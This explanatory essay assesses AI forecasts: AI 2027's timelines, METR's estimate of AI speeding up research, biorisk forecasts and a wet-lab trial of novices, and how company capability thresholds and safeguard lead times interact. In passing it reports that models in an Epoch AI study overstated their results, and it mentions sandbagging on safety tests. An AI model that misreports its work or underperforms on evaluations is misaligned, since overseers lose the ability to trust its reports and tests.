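The multiplier depends heavily on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66 percent, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75 percent, and their median was 84 percent. The group prefers the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less central. By August 2026 its estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent. Progress probably sped up, but the group had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had come in low. The baseline for some comparisons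 is also uncertain. Measured time horizons moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published graph, which contained an error.

Many of the story's descriptions have held up well. It described AI agents that were impressive but unreliable, coding tools that changed programmers' work, and models that could help with hacking and biological weapons. It also clearly got some things wrong.

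- OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but in early 2026 the leading American companies were at most two months apart.
- By mid-2026 the Chinese government has merged its AI projects and made a national priority of acquiring chips. The group has seen no sign of this.
- OpenBrain protects itself against major criminal hackers and disloyal employees. The group doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI can yet do so against their own AI agents.
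- The public cares more about AI than surveys found, which the group calls its biggest error.

A multiplier can't correct any of these. A closer race between companies, for instance, changes who could slow down without falling too far behind, whichever year it happens in.

### Slow clock or wrong mechanism?

If events run at 65 percent of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, its account of how progress works may be right but its dates too early, or the account itself may be wrong. We can't distinguish these from that one figure, because the early part of the scenario looks much like an ordinary trend. Its distinctive claim is that AI research will speed itself up dramatically, and in the scenario that mostly happens in 2027.

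Suppose progress in the story runs at one unit a month for 21 months and then, during the takeoff, at five units a month for a year. In one world, everything in the story happens at 65 percent of the speed. In another, AI never speeds up research much, and progress stays at 0.65 units a month. The two worlds are identical for the first 32 months, so a grader would report a multiplier of 65 percent in both. After that, the first world moves at 3.25 units a month and finishes the takeoff in about 18 months, while the second takes about 92 months to make the same progress.

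A grader can do better by giving more weight to the measurements that distinguish the two worlds. The most informative measurement in *AI 2027* is how much AI speeds up AI research, and in early 2026 it was among those furthest behind the scenario's schedule. Averaging it with revenue and data centres made the mechanism look better supported than it was at the time.

Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than the feedback loop. The speed-up that Epoch AI found in three of four capability measures seems to have come from reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering. Someone grading a forecast by the faster curve alone might credit the loop for a gain that came from people inventing a new training method.

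### Testing the feedback directly

Two studies from October 2026 tested parts of the loop and got very different results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method.

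In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. They compared it with the best attempt on each task from 24 human experts. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

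Choosing good experiments within a set task is apparently easier for AI than inventing a method from scratch. Epoch AI's result is good evidence that AI couldn't replace human researchers in October 2026, but weaker evidence against the loop, which needs AI only to make research faster. *TasteVal* also raises doubt about the AI Futures Model, in which AI automates coding before research taste, because AI beat experts on these taste tasks while companies still employed plenty of programmers. Eight tasks are too few to show that this order is wrong. In August, though, Lifland had already raised his estimate of how fast research taste improves, after seeing early results from a similar evaluation.

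The most direct evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and interviewing about fifteen employees, and their main estimate was a speed-up by a factor of 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

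In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. His best point is that METR ruled out training compute but not experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to try out ideas. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. In one published model, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI.

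Tadepalli also doubts what employees report. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff put their speedup as high as 12. He calculates that even a speedup of 7 would mean the company would rather fire 98 percent of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about similar trade-offs, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their headcount, or 30 percent of their computing power, to keep the newest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli estimates that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. This understates AI's total contribution because the comparison is with an older model rather than no AI, and Tadepalli thinks the true figure is higher. Multiplying his two effects gives about 1.4, which is well below METR's main estimate but the same as its figure for all companies,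 though that may be a coincidence.

METR's result also counted against the AI Futures Model. Lifland and colleagues interpreted it as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The model correctly predicted that AI would accelerate research but badly underestimated how much it would do so by then.

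The group responded in part by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Adding a second estimate, for May 2026, made the date later. Cruder methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. This filtering assumes that the model is sound and METR's estimate is accurate, but a surprise of this size should lower confidence in at least one of them.

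Suppose a forecaster trusts the model's 4 percent, and thinks METR would report such a speed-up 60 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, she should put the chance that it's real at 20 percent. Now suppose she had instead given the model a 50 percent chance of being right, and the other 50 percent to an alternative that puts the chance of the speed-up at 30 percent. After the same report, she should put the chance that the speed-up is real at about 55 percent and lower her trust in the model from 50 percent to 32 percent. The group looked for errors in its model and used several other methods, but it hadn't reached firm conclusions about what went wrong.

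Others accept the acceleration but put the dates later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report after ignoring earlier signs. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports two estimates of the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert: more than 50 percent from Kokotajlo and about 20 percent from Ege Erdil of Mechanize. Erdil's median for the full automation of work is 2040. Tadepalli expects later dates because METR measured only progress on AI research, and becoming superhuman in other fields may require data that AI companies can't collect quickly.

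### Arguments that AI could not do something

People have also used mechanisms to argue that AI would never manage some task. Several of these arguments have failed, and for different reasons.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a neural network with a single layer of adjustable connections can't perform certain simple tasks, such as reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The proof is still correct, but they also guessed that adding layers wouldn't help. By 1986, researchers had shown how to train networks with several layers that perform these tasks easily.

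The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in the 1960s that strong chess players sense which part of the board matters, so programs that only counted out moves would stay weak. He may well have been right about how people play, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second.

In a January 2022 interview, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no language model would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. By 2023, chatbots correctly answered that the object would move. Either some text contained the information or the models worked it out from related facts.

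In each case, the argument ruled out one way of achieving a result, and people took it to rule out the result itself. Arguments that cover every possible method have held up better. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, and AI progress will not change that.

A list of failures exaggerates how often such arguments fail, though, because a claim that something will never happen can be proved wrong but not right. Tadepalli's point about data is safer because it isn't a claim about what will never happen. If an AI with superhuman research skills quickly became superhuman in fields where data is scarce, that would be evidence against his point.

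### Causal models against trend lines

*AI 2027* and the 2025 survey of 421 forecasters both overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of real software problems, and underestimated revenue. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025, when the best was 74.5, and the survey's median for the end of the year was about seven points too high. *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast for OpenAI was 10 percent too low, and the survey's forecast for three companies combined was 47 percent too low. The comparison isn't quite fair to the survey, because *AI 2027* drew on about three more months of information and the survey had given its participants an outdated starting figure.

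Over longer periods, neither extrapolating trends nor modeling how progress works has been clearly more accurate. In mid-2025, simply extending the time horizon trend gave a better forecast than the argument that more reinforcement learning would bring a sudden jump. In 2026, both approaches predicted slower progress than occurred. Trend lines missed the acceleration because they assume there won't be one, and the AI Futures Model missed it because it predicted that the feedback would build up later.

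The two approaches also overlap. The AI Futures Model originally used METR's time horizon trend to set the date of the Automated Coder, so comparing the model with the trend partly compares the trend with itself. The clearest advantage of causal models is that people can find out why a forecast was wrong, which a bend in a trend line doesn't show. Crox, for example, could trace most of the error in Bio Anchors to one number and recalculate the date.

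Perhaps four causal models are well known, counting Davidson's revision of Bio Anchors and the original model behind *AI 2027*, and they share authors, data or both. None of the main events they forecast had happened by December 2026, so there are no outcomes to check those dates against. Even a handful of outcomes wouldn't show which approach is better. If two equally good approaches were scored on five independent events, one of them would win four or more 38 percent of the time.

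## Biological risk: the conditional estimate and the date, graded separately

Few forecasters have published separate numbers for a condition, its consequence and its date. The Forecasting Research Institute collected all three for biological risk in 2025, and enough has happened since to grade some of them. AI met the condition more than five years before most participants expected. A laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 then found that AI helped novices much less than forecasters had predicted.

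### Five times the risk, if AI matches the virologists

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 percent. The participants then estimated this chance again under thirteen scenarios about what AI could do. In one, AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. Under that assumption, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5 percent. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

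Most participants thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched it by April 2025. The institute thinks AI had probably also met a second condition, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested models released from November 2022 to April 2025 and found that the best score on the text-only part of the virology test had risen more than fourfold. Nobody had published that trend when the participants answered, so they could not simply have extended it.

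The experts' overall estimate depended on the condition being unlikely. If *p* is the probability that AI meets the condition in time, and *r* is the percentage risk if it doesn't, then

0.3 = *p* × 1.5 + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Since *r* can't be negative, *p* can't be more than 20 percent. The published figures are medians, so an individual expert's estimates don't have to satisfy the equation exactly. Someone who held both views should have switched from 0.3 to 1.5 percent on learning of o3's result.

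However, the conditional estimate also included dates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants were asked to assume that AI achieved the result in the first quarter of 2026 and to estimate the risk for 2028. o3 matched the virologists a year earlier than assumed, which left more time for people who might misuse AI to learn and for everyone else to prepare.

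The experts also estimated how much safeguards would help. If AI let half of non-experts synthesise influenza, they put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent. Their estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also stopped users from getting around their models' safety rules and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On those figures, the two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, whenever AI reached that level.

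### What forecasters expected of the laboratory trial

The nonprofit Active Site ran the 2025 laboratory trial of 153 novices. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of the novices would finish all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table gives their median forecasts.

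| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest on both percentages and the virologists were furthest off, though the groups are small enough that chance could explain the difference. The ratios suggest a different ranking. The virologists greatly overestimated what novices could do unaided, but they expected AI to improve novices' chances by only about a third. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from every task and estimated that AI made novices 1.32 times as likely to finish the core tasks, with a 95 percent range of 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists may therefore have been roughly right about the effect of AI, and wrong mainly about how well novices would do without it.

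The trial is strong evidence against the 27 percent forecast. If that forecast had been right, the chance of four or fewer of the 77 people finishing would have been about one in a million. The trial is much weaker evidence that AI gave no help. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8 percent would finish without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but so few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

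AI did seem to help with parts of the work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, including 69 percent against 55 percent on cell culture. Participants had to pass three tasks to count as finishing, so one or two lucky people could change the main result.

The forecasters had assumed too strong a link between test scores and practical help, at least for the models of mid-2025. Experts write the questions in biology benchmarks, using the right technical terms. Hong and colleagues suggest novices may not know what to ask or fail to notice when an answer is wrong. Participants who used AI more did no better on cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think it had helped them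 less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The answer also depends on how one measures help. A forecaster who doubted in early 2025 that AI would help beginners much would have been right about this trial but probably wrong about the biological risk level OpenAI assigned its own models that year.

### How the trial changed the risk estimates

Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results and asked again about the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who answered, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

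The first of those medians, 0.3 percent, is lower than the earlier study would suggest. The institute had already published o3's virology result by then, so forecasters who accepted the conditional estimate should have started near 1.5 percent. Their question was also slightly broader because it included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have made their estimates higher, if anything. These forecasters may have disagreed with the first group, or may not have heard about o3. AI matching a team of virologists may also have sounded more alarming as a hypothetical than it did once it had happened.

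Estimates based on what novices could do in a laboratory were more consistent. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that half the participants in a future trial finished the core tasks, the median risk estimate was 1.3 percent. The 2025 experts had estimated 1.25 percent for a world in which AI let half of non-experts synthesise influenza. This agreement suggests that people reason more consistently from a practical ability than from a test score, though both groups could still be wrong.

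The forecasters in the first study placed the danger too far in the future, and those in the second overestimated how much AI would help. Different people made these errors about different things, but a single combined forecast could hide errors of both kinds. Suppose someone in early 2025 had given AI a 10 percent chance of matching the virologists in time, and thought a match would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk. She would have added 0.12 points to her overall forecast. If AI was certain to match them, but the match added only 0.12 points, her overall forecast would have been exactly right even though both of its parts were wrong by a factor of ten.

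### Can anyone test a 1.5 percent chance?

A critic could fairly say that nobody will ever know whether 1.5 percent was correct. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.3 or 1.5 percent. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, her confidence in the higher figure should drop from 50 percent to 49.7. Ten years without an epidemic should lower it to 47 percent. Lowering it to 5 percent would take about 240 such years, and AI and the safeguards around it would change before then.

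She would learn more from an epidemic, which would raise her confidence in the higher figure to 83 percent if it came in the first year. But she would have to know that people had caused it. Tabarrok (2026), in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, calls a laboratory leak a plausible but unproven origin for COVID, more than six years after that pandemic began. Parry and colleagues also counted accidental releases as human-caused, so even an epidemic confirmed as human-caused might be unrelated to AI.

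The usual reply is that researchers can test the steps leading up to the catastrophe. In a very simple version,

extra yearly risk = attempts per year × (success rate with AI − success rate without it)

Suppose an attempt required only the trial's core tasks. The forecasters expected AI to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points. For that increase to add 1.2 points to the yearly risk, there would have to be an attempt about once every twelve years. At the same rate of attempts, the trial's pooled estimate, a rise from 6.6 percent to about 8.7 percent, would add less than 0.2 points. A trial can therefore change the conditional estimate a great deal without waiting for an epidemic.

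This only works for the steps that researchers can test. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and its participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. The number of attempts is even harder to measure. Tabarrok describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic listed five cases where researchers had used its models for work that might help someone develop a biological weapon. Nobody knows whether the researchers meant to build weapons, or how many similar cases Anthropic missed.

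The forecasters seem to have allowed for this. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a trial in which 25 percent finished with AI and 5 percent without it, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, perhaps because accidents and skilled attackers already account for much of the total.

Repeating the questions would at least show whether forecasters follow their own conditional estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) does this every week with AI models as the forecasters, and also collects their estimates of how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. If AI then speeds up and the forecasts don't move as those estimates implied, at least one set of answers must be flawed. This comparison tests whether the answers are consistent, but not whether they are accurate.

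### Newer models and the next trial

The forecasters' next testable prediction is about a repeat of the trial. After learning the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7 percent of novices with AI to finish the core tasks in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ranged from 6 to 7.5 percent.

They may have overcorrected. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work, but thought these could find larger effects. The 2026 models they tested made fewer mistakes and handled badly worded questions much better, which matters for novices.

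Their reanalysis can be used to estimate roughly how much good advice might help. In the gene-cloning task, 12 of the 77 people with AI succeeded. If everyone who requested materials had chosen correctly, and had then succeeded as often as the people who actually chose correctly, the number would have been about 25. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may already have been more capable. Better advice on cloning also would not by itself get many more people through all three core tasks, because only 18 percent of the AI group succeeded at another of them, virus production.

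A repeat of the same size would be an imprecise test of the 7 percent forecast. With 77 people, a result between 6 and 7.5 percent requires exactly five finishers, which would happen less than one time in five even if the true rate were 7 percent. But a jump to 25 percent would be easy to see.

METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, because companies released four new frontier models while this one was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and METR thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than the money.

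Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more from AI because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though no plan was fully workable. The test involved no laboratory work, so its results could overstate AI's practical help, as benchmark scores did.

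Companies have begun testing AI on work closer to that of a real laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because existing benchmarks use charts and images chosen for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, using harmless organisms. If AI could one day run automated equipment from start to finish, a novice's lack of manual skill would matter much less. That would be a different mechanism from the one Active Site tested, so another trial of novices working by hand could miss the change.

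## Which decisions need a date, and which need only a threshold

Governments and companies can do a lot about dangerous AI capabilities without predicting when they will arrive. Some precautions are worth taking whatever the date, and some rules can take effect when a test shows that a model has reached a stated level. But if a safeguard takes years to build, someone has to start before any test can show the danger, and deciding when to start depends on a forecast of when the capability will arrive.

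### Precautions for any date

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on timelines. Whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it works nothing like today's models, a government will need people who can test AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums for talking to other countries. These investments resemble building codes, which protect people from earthquakes without anyone having to predict when one will strike. Other policies depend on the date, such as imposing strict safety requirements now, which makes sense only if AGI is close, or waiting to see what happens to jobs, which makes sense only if it isn't.

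Sarma and colleagues would use forecasts the way military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and officials could likewise ask which AI futures are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for. This is good advice about which plans to write, but officials need at least rough probabilities to decide how much to spend on each. The review recognises this problem, and warns that people can use the risk of catastrophe to defend almost any precaution, and that hasty rules may protect large companies from competition or discourage useful research.

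It also matches each kind of policy to the evidence that should trigger it. Security measures should depend on what models can demonstrably do, even before the models are released, while help for workers can follow job losses and falling wages. Support for research should continue regardless. Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials should stop assuming longer timelines if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research.

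These triggers aren't meant to work as automatic "trip wires", though. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were expected to stay hard for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people argue about what they mean once a model passes them.

### How the companies' thresholds work

AI companies have gone further and tied particular safeguards to *capability thresholds*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in August 2026, has two levels. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model at the High level, and during development for a model at the Critical level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also lists thresholds and the company's own plans for each.

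| Policy | Threshold | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create a known threat | Protect the model from theft, and block misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards |
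| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current filters and security controls, or stronger ones |
| Anthropic, automated research | Could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and publish risk reports |

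Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced them, it promised to run early-warning tests often enough to get notice before a model reached one. Under that original framework, if safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause development or release, or take extra steps such as more precise testing. The current version is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and a note from April 2026 adds a new set of Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but finds that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

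How much a threshold constrains a developer depends on what the developer has promised to do when it is reached. Anthropic at first committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following those recommendations if others don't. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor near the same level has strong safeguards. The change may be a sensible response to competition, but reaching a threshold no longer guarantees that Anthropic will stop.

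### What happened when OpenAI's model reached one

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, prompted partly by a separate security incident. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached the Critical level.

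This is good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does, even when obeying it is burdensome. OpenAI acted on a suspicion more than three weeks before it was sure. But the safeguards weren't ready. In April 2025 the framework left the Critical safeguards to be specified later, and 16 months on, OpenAI was still moving its work into more secure environments.

OpenAI could make up for this by pausing, because it controlled the model, but a government usually can't. If a company in another country releases a dangerous model for anyone to download, officials can't stop people from using it while they finish their defences.

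### A threshold still needs a forecast of speed

Suppose a safeguard takes *L* months to put in place, and the measured ability doubles every *d* months. While people build the safeguard, the ability grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

If a safeguard takes 12 months to prepare and the ability doubles every five months, a company that waits for the dangerous level to start work will have models at about 5.3 times that level when the safeguard is ready. To be ready in time, it must start at about a fifth of the dangerous level. For example, if the danger begins when AI can do 160-hour tasks, work on the safeguard has to begin when AI can do tasks of about 30 hours.

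The table shows where the trigger must be set, as a share of the dangerous level, for three of the doubling times forecasters have used for AI's time horizon.

| Lead time | Doubling every 7 months | Every 5 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 66% | 59% |
| 12 months | 30% | 19% | 12.5% |
| 24 months | 9% | 4% | 2% |

A company has to forecast the speed of progress to decide where to set its trigger. An error in that forecast matters little for a safeguard that takes three months to put in place, but a great deal for one that takes two years. Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months, and the company sets its trigger to give 12 months' warning if the ability doubles every five months. If the ability doubles every four months instead, the warning lasts only 9.6 months and the safeguard arrives 2.4 months late.

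The calculation also needs a measure on which "a fifth" is meaningful. Task length is one, but exam scores aren't, because a fifth of a passing score doesn't represent a fifth of the ability. If an ability appears suddenly, reaching any fraction of it gives little warning.

Anthropic's first policy tried to set such a margin by calling for tests that would leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute. Epoch AI's data gave a growth rate of 10.7-fold a year for the years after 2020. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about nine months, and up to three of those could pass before the next scheduled test. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. The 2024 version of the policy replaced the number with informal estimates of how much the test results would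 improve with further progress.

OpenAI accounts for time differently. Its High level for AI self-improvement is a milestone on the way to the Critical level, and according to its framework, the necessary investments in safety and security must be well advanced by then. This argument depends on lead time, but the framework gives no estimate of how long the investments will take or how soon the Critical level will follow.

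### Late and faulty tests

Testing uses up part of the warning time. If a company tests every three months and takes another two to interpret the results, a safeguard that takes 12 months to put in place needs up to 17 months of warning. If capability doubles every five months, the trigger then has to drop from a fifth of the dangerous level to less than a tenth. If the test might also miss half of what the model can do, the trigger has to drop to about a twentieth.

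Tests sometimes miss capabilities. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as allowing several attempts, though it thought the resulting risk was low. OpenAI's framework also covers *sandbagging*, in which a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real use. One remedy it lists is to assume the model is as capable as it could plausibly be.

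Slow tests can be out of date before they finish. Anthropic (2026), explaining the February rewrite, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials give better evidence, but newer models come out before the trials end, as happened with the 2025 trial. Anthropic has therefore adopted the stricter safeguards as a precaution when it can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. That is sensible for one company, but Anthropic found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

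Anthropic's threshold for automated research is just as hard to apply. One way to meet it is for AI progress to run at twice its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is too uncertain to show whether the company has met this condition. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and acknowledges that it has been difficult to define precisely.

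A company can allow for all this by setting the trigger lower. But if it lowers the trigger far enough, current models will already exceed it, and the threshold rule will require the company to start now.

### When to start

A simple rule can decide whether to start building a safeguard this year or wait until next year. Start now if

chance of arrival within the lead time × loss avoided > cost of starting now

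Here the loss avoided is the harm prevented by having the safeguard a year sooner. If the capability arrives before the safeguard is ready, each year of delay in starting adds a year without protection. The cost is only the extra expense of starting this year instead of next, such as money tied up early or work that may need redoing. The rule slightly understates the case for starting because it leaves out the chance that the capability arrives in the year just after the lead time ends.

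Suppose that once the capability exists, having any one of three safeguards a year sooner would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. One forecaster expects the capability early and another expects it late. All the numbers are invented.

| | Filter on AI answers | Law on screening DNA orders | New vaccine factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 6 months | 3 years | 7 years |
| Cost of starting now | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion | $1 billion |
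| Early forecast: chance within lead time | 2% | 15% | 40% |
| Early forecast: expected gain | $0.1 billion | $0.75 billion | $2 billion |
| Early forecast: decision | Wait | Start | Start |
| Late forecast: chance within lead time | 0.5% | 3% | 15% |
| Late forecast: expected gain | $0.025 billion | $0.15 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Late forecast: decision | Wait | Start | Wait |

The two forecasters can agree about the filter and the law even if they disagree about the date. The filter is quick to build, so it can wait until a test shows that models are getting close to the dangerous capability. The law is cheap enough to start on under either forecast. Only the decision about the factories depends on which forecaster is right.

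Even the decision to start the factories doesn't require predicting the year of arrival. Starting them pays if the chance of arrival within seven years is above 20 percent, which is the $1 billion cost divided by the $5 billion loss. Two officials who put that chance at 40 and 70 percent disagree a good deal about the date, but both should start the factories.

### Choices that cannot wait for a threshold

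Legislation often takes too long for a threshold to trigger it. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years later. Over that period, an ability that doubles every five months would grow more than a thousandfold. Legislators who wanted such a law ready on time would have had to start when models had less than a thousandth of the dangerous level of ability, and they would probably have learned little from any test at that point.

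The law itself can still contain a threshold. Legislators need a forecast to decide when to pass it, but they can write its strictest rules to apply only once a measured capability reaches a set level. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about unemployment insurance and retraining. Governments can wait for job losses before paying out, but they need years to set up the schemes.

Decisions about construction and research also need an estimated date. Computing centres take years to plan and build. A research funder may have to choose between a two-year project on protecting current models and an eight-year project on a more reliable kind of AI. The longer project will probably finish too late if the danger is three years away, unless AI speeds it up. If the danger is fifteen years away, the shorter project may protect models that nobody uses by then.

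A government that begins a two-year project at the start of 2027 would finish in time for AGI in 2030, but not for AGI in 2027. The difference matters little to someone building general expertise, but Sarma and colleagues go too far when they call it "a distinction of limited operational consequence".

Deciding which safeguard to start first takes less information, because only the gap between the dates matters. Suppose a cyber danger is 12 months away and its safeguard takes six months to build, while a biological danger is 24 months away and its safeguard takes 20. If separate teams build them, the biological team must start by month four and the cyber team by month six. The biological team still has the earlier deadline if both dangers turn out to be a year further off, but not if only the biological danger is.

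### Do official rules ask for dates?

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The EU code, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for dates. Its safety chapter requires signatories to divide risks into tiers and to include in their safety frameworks "estimates of timelines" for when they "reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier that any of their existing models has reached.

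The estimates can be ranges or probability distributions, and companies must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. This is close to what the starting rule needs. However, each company defines its own tiers and makes predictions only about its own models, so a government can't use these estimates to tell when a rival's model will become dangerous. Signatories give the full framework to the EU's AI Office but need to publish at most a summary, so outsiders may be unable to check how accurate the dates were.

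California's law requires large developers to explain how they define and assess their capability thresholds, but not to predict when they will reach them.

### A missed date or a warning without one

If a forecaster names a year and gets it wrong, people may ignore the next warning, just as some wrote off the whole Parkfield experiment when its forecast window closed. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false alarms. Tornado warnings are much more frequent than forecasts of a new AI capability, so people have more chances to learn to ignore them, but the risk is similar.

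Forecasters can apparently change their dates in public and still be taken seriously. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, even though the group had repeatedly revised its dates. This is a single case, and he changed his dates before they passed, which may hurt a forecaster's credibility less than missing them.

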